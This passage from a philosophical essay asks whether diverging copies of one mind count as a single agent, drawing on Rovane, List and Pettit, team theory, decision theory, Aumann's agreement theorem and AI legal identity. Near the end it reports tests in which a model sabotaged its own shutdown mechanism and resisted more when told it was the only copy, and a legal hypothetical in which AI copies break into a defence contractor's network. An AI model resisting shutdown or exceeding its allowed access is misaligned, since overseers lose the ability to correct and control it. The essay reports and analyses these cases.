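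Rovane (2017), in *Is group agency a social phenomenon?*, objects that even a single body doesn't guarantee a single agent. A body needs coordinated movement, which other animals also have, but agency takes more. For Rovane, an agent exists wherever there is a commitment to *overall rational unity*, which means resolving contradictions, accepting what one's beliefs imply, ranking one's options consistently, and trying to do what is best given everything one thinks.

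Rovane thinks projects, rather than biology, determine what "everything" includes. Her example is a philosophy department designing its PhD programme. If the members simply vote, the only reason they can give a student who questions a requirement is that the vote went that way. If they pool all their thoughts about the programme and work out what those thoughts jointly support, the department has reasons of its own. Those thoughts then belong to the department's point of view, and each professor's remaining thoughts can form an agent "somewhat smaller than human size".

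Copies whose messages take years to arrive could still act as one agent if the project were slow enough. If the Earth and Centauri copies had two hundred years to decide where to send the next ship, they could exchange and answer arguments 22 times. Their everyday decisions, and anything they kept from each other, would belong to smaller, local agents. As long as the Mars copy hides Wim's illness from the others, no decision they make together can take it into account.

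The main difficulty is saying how much contact the commitment requires. Rovane holds that one agent's thoughts must track and respond to one another, but also that an agent can fall short of its commitment and still have it, if it treats falling short as a failure. Copies that exchanged one letter a century might claim to have the commitment, and it's unclear how little contact they could have before the claim meant nothing.

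It also seems odd that a professor's thoughts about the PhD programme should stop being the professor's own. Rovane finds only one clear case in which the members of a group agent remain whole agents. This is Rousseau's ideal political community, which exists only to serve ends that each citizen already has. Copies that still share their values might be another such case, since each could pursue the group's aims as its own.

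In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2015) uses a less demanding account of agency that he developed with Philip Pettit. It defines an agent as any system that has beliefs about its surroundings, has desires about how they should be, and can act on both. Beliefs and desires are defined only by what they do in the system. The shoppers in a supermarket have no such states as a group, but a firm or a court can. Two people carrying a piano downstairs act jointly without forming a further agent, because their individual intentions are enough to explain what they do. List argues tentatively that group agents have no experiences, so he doesn't think being one agent requires one stream of consciousness.

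To be a group agent in this sense, the copies would need a procedure for forming group beliefs, and majority voting can fail. List and Pettit studied this problem in other work. For example, three copies might agree that they should replace a pump if it is failing and a new one would arrive in time, but not otherwise.

| | Is the pump failing? | Would a new one arrive in time? | Should we replace it? |
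|---|---|---|---|
| Earth copy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moon copy | Yes | No | No |
| Mars copy | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each copy's answers are consistent, but the majority answers contradict each other. The copies could avoid this by voting only on the first two questions and working out the third from the results. They would then replace the pump, even though two of the three think they shouldn't. In that case it makes sense to say the group has a view of its own.

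Distance would slow a group of copies down but not necessarily break it up. Trading companies once held together while running overseas posts by letters that took months to arrive.

The usual worry about this account is that it counts too many things as agents. List concedes that even a thermostat might count as one in a very basic sense, but says little is gained by treating it that way when a mechanical explanation is available. A similar argument could be made against treating the copies as one agent. If each copy simply does what its values recommend in its own surroundings, we can explain everything the five copies do by treating them as separate agents, without adding a sixth agent made up of all five.

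### The same aim but different information

In the 1950s, the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner began to study groups whose members want the same outcome but know different things. They called such a group a *team*. Each member follows a rule that assigns an action to everything the member might observe. The best plan is the set of rules with the highest expected payoff, and the members can choose it together before they separate. For two members who observe *y*₁ and *y*₂, the plan consists of two rules, *a*₁ and *a*₂, chosen to maximise

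E[*u*(*a*₁(*y*₁), *a*₂(*y*₂), *θ*)],

where *u* is the payoff they share and *θ* is the state of the world.

For example, the Earth and Mars copies might share a reserve fund that can pay for one purchase. At noon each day, each copy has an independent 50% chance of seeing a good use for it. The opportunity lasts ten minutes, too short for a message from the other planet to arrive. The team gains 10 if only one copy uses the fund, but loses 10 if both do, because they default.

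Suppose both copies follow the same rule, and let *x* be the probability that a given copy uses the fund on a given day. The expected gain is

10 × 2*x*(1 − *x*) − 10*x*² = 20*x* − 30*x*².

If each takes every opportunity, *x* is 1/2 and the expected gain is 2.5. The best value of *x* is 1/3, which they can reach by taking two opportunities in three at random.

| Plan | Expected gain per day |
|---|---|
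| Both copies take every opportunity | 2.5 |
| Both take two opportunities in three, at random | 3.33 |
| Only the Earth copy may use the fund | 5 |
| The copies can consult each other in time | 7.5 |

With communication, they gain 10 whenever at least one of them has an opportunity, which happens three-quarters of the time.

The copies do better here with different roles, even though one of them then ignores every opportunity it sees, so making them more alike wouldn't help. A list of random numbers saved on the day of copying wouldn't help by itself, because both copies would read the same number and couldn't tell whose turn it was. They can take different roles while keeping the same values and memories if both store the rule "the copy on Earth uses the fund" and each knows where it is.

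Roles also reduce the losses from delay. If the opportunities lasted an hour, the Earth copy could use the fund at once, and the Mars copy could wait twelve minutes to learn whether the Earth copy had used it. The Mars copy could then use the fund on the quarter of days when only it had an opportunity. Even if waiting halved the value of its purchases, the expected gain would be 5 + 1.25 = 6.25.

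Finding the best plan can be extremely hard. Suppose each copy sees one of two signals a day, then chooses between two actions. Over ten days, its rule has to cover 2,046 possible sequences of signals, so there are 2²⁰⁴⁶ possible rules, a number with more than 600 digits, and the copies have to find the best pair of rules. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that for a broad class of such problems, even with only two decision-makers, no method can always find the best plan in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This result concerns the worst cases, and the copies could often settle for a good plan instead of the best one.

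The theory also assumes that the members have the same aim. If each copy values something about itself, such as its own survival, the copies have different aims and are not a team in this sense, however similar they are.

### Predicting a copy without hearing from it

Copies without a plan may still be able to predict each other. Two calculators of the same model give the same answer to the same sum, although nothing connects them. Two copies that face the same choice may likewise decide the same way because they go through the same reasoning.

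This could help even copies that care only about themselves. In Shulman's example of trading computing time, applied here to two such copies, each must decide, without hearing from the other, whether to give up one hour so that the other gains three. The table shows what the first copy gains or loses.

| | The other gives | The other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| The first copy gives | +2 hours | −1 hour |
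| The first copy keeps | +3 hours | 0 |

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed *functional decision theory* for problems like this. They think an agent should choose as if it were deciding the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. Two copies running the same procedure will both give or both keep, so the only possible results are +2 and 0, and they should give. Wei Dai had earlier proposed *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned which situation it was in. Such a policy resembles a team's plan, except that one procedure chooses for every place where it runs.

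Causal decision theorists answer that one copy's choice has no effect on the other's. Whatever the other copy does, the first ends up an hour better off if it keeps its hour. They accept that copies who give will do better on average than copies who keep, but say this is only because the givers have generous partners. A causal reasoner can still do what Shulman's emulation did and bind both copies before the copying, when its choice affects them both. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what copies should do if no plan was made in advance.

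Causal and functional reasoners can choose differently in the reserve fund case even when the copies share an aim. Suppose neither copy knows which planet it is on, so they can't assign roles. If a causal reasoner expects the other copy to take two opportunities in three, it calculates an expected gain of 3.33 whether or not it uses the fund, so it has no reason to prefer the random rule that is best for the pair. A functional reasoner picks that rule because it is choosing for both copies.

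Prediction becomes less reliable as the copies diverge. Let *s* be the probability that the other copy still reasons about such choices in the same way and so will make the same decision, and assume that otherwise its decision is unrelated. A copy that gives loses one hour and gets three hours back with probability *s*, so on the functional view giving is worthwhile only if 3*s* > 1, or *s* is more than a third.

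Most differences in memory wouldn't matter. The Mars copy could know everything about Wim and still think about computing time just as the Earth copy does. But if one of them had read the causal decision theorists and been convinced, the two would no longer think about it the same way. Each copy also has to know that the other faces the same choice, and the Centauri copy's evidence about how Earth's copies think is always years old.

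The philosopher William MacAskill raised a more basic problem in a 2019 critique. He imagined a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. Whether the two calculators compute the same function depends on how people read their symbols. This hardly matters for copies that match exactly, but functional decision theory needs a definite answer to whether two copies run the same procedure, and there may not be one after they have diverged.

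### Agreeing about the facts

Copies can act together more easily if they have the same beliefs. Unlike any two people, they started with the same *prior*, the probabilities they assigned to everything before their separate experiences.

In 1976, Robert Aumann proved that if two people share a prior and their estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge between them, the estimates must be equal. The same proof applies to copies on Mars and Earth that share a prior. If their estimates are common knowledge, the Mars copy's estimate must be the same, say 70%, in every situation compatible with what the copies commonly know. The event's average probability across those situations, weighted by the shared prior, is then also 70%. The Earth copy's estimate must equal the same average for the same reason, so the two estimates are equal.

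In practice, the copies would learn from each other's estimates. Suppose both began by thinking there was a 50% chance that a type of pump was faulty. The Mars copy's evidence then raises its estimate to 80% (odds of 4 to 1), while the Earth copy's evidence lowers its estimate to 33% (1 to 2). If the two bodies of evidence are independent given the truth about the pump, the combined odds are 4 × ½, or 2 to 1, so both copies should move to 67%. They need to exchange only two numbers, however many maintenance reports each has read.

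Evnine (2005), in *Containing Multitudes*, describes a simpler way to stay in agreement, which is to treat someone as an expert. *A* treats *B* as an expert about a claim *Q* if

P*ᴬ*(*Q* | P*ᴮ*(*Q*) = *r*) = *r*,

so that *A* adopts whatever probability *B* has. Evnine suggests that a person is unified partly by treating later selves this way, because they will normally know more. Two copies that did it to each other would just swap 80% and 33%. Evnine's groups avoid this by ranking their experts. In a version of the children's whispering game, for instance, each child trusts whoever sat closest to the first speaker. The copies could similarly defer to whichever was closest to the event, although they would then ignore what the others had noticed.

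When two reasoners' bodies of evidence overlap, exchanging two numbers may not be enough for them to agree. Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that two reasoners with a common prior can, with high probability, agree to within ε by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each of them knows. Agreement to within ten percentage points takes on the order of a hundred bits, and agreement to within one point takes on the order of ten thousand.

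This is less useful to distant copies than it sounds, because they have to send those bits back and forth. Taking turns to send a hundred one-bit messages would take about 20 hours between Earth and Mars, and 440 years between Earth and Alpha Centauri. The Centauri copy would usually do better to send all its relevant evidence in one message.

Drift can break several of the assumptions behind these results:

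- **A common prior.** If the Mars copy has only learned new facts, its prior is unchanged. If months with Wim have made it more trusting, it may weigh the same evidence differently.
- **Honesty.** A copy with different aims might gain by misreporting its estimate.
- **Knowing how the other reasons.** The Earth copy can't tell how much evidence lies behind "80%" unless it knows how the Mars copy arrived at the figure.

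Aumann's theorem also requires common knowledge, which messages with uncertain delays can't strictly provide, though Aaronson's approximate version avoids this requirement. All these results are about agreement on facts, so the copies could agree that Wim has a 70% chance of recovering and still disagree about whether to tell the doctor.

### Who has to keep the promise?

If the Mars copy promises Wim to tell nobody, are the Earth copies bound too? Korsgaard suggests one answer by comparing an agent to a state. A minister's signature binds a country because its citizens have authorized certain people to decide for them. By the same reasoning, the Mars copy can bind the others if they agreed beforehand that any copy may make promises for all of them. Without such an agreement, it is not enough that they would have made the same promise. Rovane (2006), in *Why do individuals matter?*, lists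 exchanging promises among the things persons do with one another. If the copies need contracts among themselves to cooperate, that is some evidence that they are separate agents.

Courts may face similar questions about AI systems much sooner. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an AI agent that starts seventeen copies of itself to improve a home internet connection and brings in several other companies' models. Some of them break into a defence contractor's network, and nobody can tell which. They distinguish two kinds of identity that the law needs to establish. *Thin identity* links each action to a human who can be held responsible. *Thick identity* sorts the AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty affects the unit that caused the harm.

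Thick identity matters because people can't watch everything their AI agents do. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her, so the law must treat them as two agents. But if each is satisfied when either gets what she wants, Anna will willingly confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty all her money. The law must then treat them as one agent and punish both. On this approach, the number of agents depends on what they want, not on whether they share memories.

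It isn't clear which kind of twin today's AI systems resemble. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 tests by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when they read that the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest some models care about their copies. The evidence is weak, because the same instructions included a statement that the models would never run again.

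One proposal would avoid having to answer this question directly. An "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, would have identifiable human owners but AI managers, and could own property, sign contracts and be sued. A manager would hold a secret digital key and could give other AI systems limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. Anyone doing business with the company could check these permissions in a public registry. The company would be responsible for everything done with its credentials, and its contracts would outlast the copy that signed them.

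Arbel and colleagues expect these companies to become coherent agents by themselves. A manager that gave full control to a system with different goals could lose the company's money, including what it needs to pay for computing. Managers would therefore have reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals, and companies that chose badly would go bankrupt. An AI that cared about its copies' success as much as its own could share its key with them, but one that wanted to be the one to achieve the goal would keep the key.

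But bankruptcy works slowly, and only after a bad choice has done harm, possibly to people who never dealt with the company. Arbel and colleagues also doubt that enough companies would adopt the system voluntarily, and they think the law should eventually require it for AI agents that act in public.

Distance would weaken the system further. If the managers on Earth cancelled the Centauri copy's permissions, the registry at Centauri would still list them as valid for at least 4.4 years. Small spending limits would help, much as dividing the money in advance protects a shared bank account.

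If the five copies ran an A-corp, a contract signed by the Mars copy with the company's credentials would bind the company, whichever copies managed it later. But the promise to Wim was private and carried no credentials. The Earth copies would have to decide for themselves whether they had ever authorized the Mars copy to make that promise for them.
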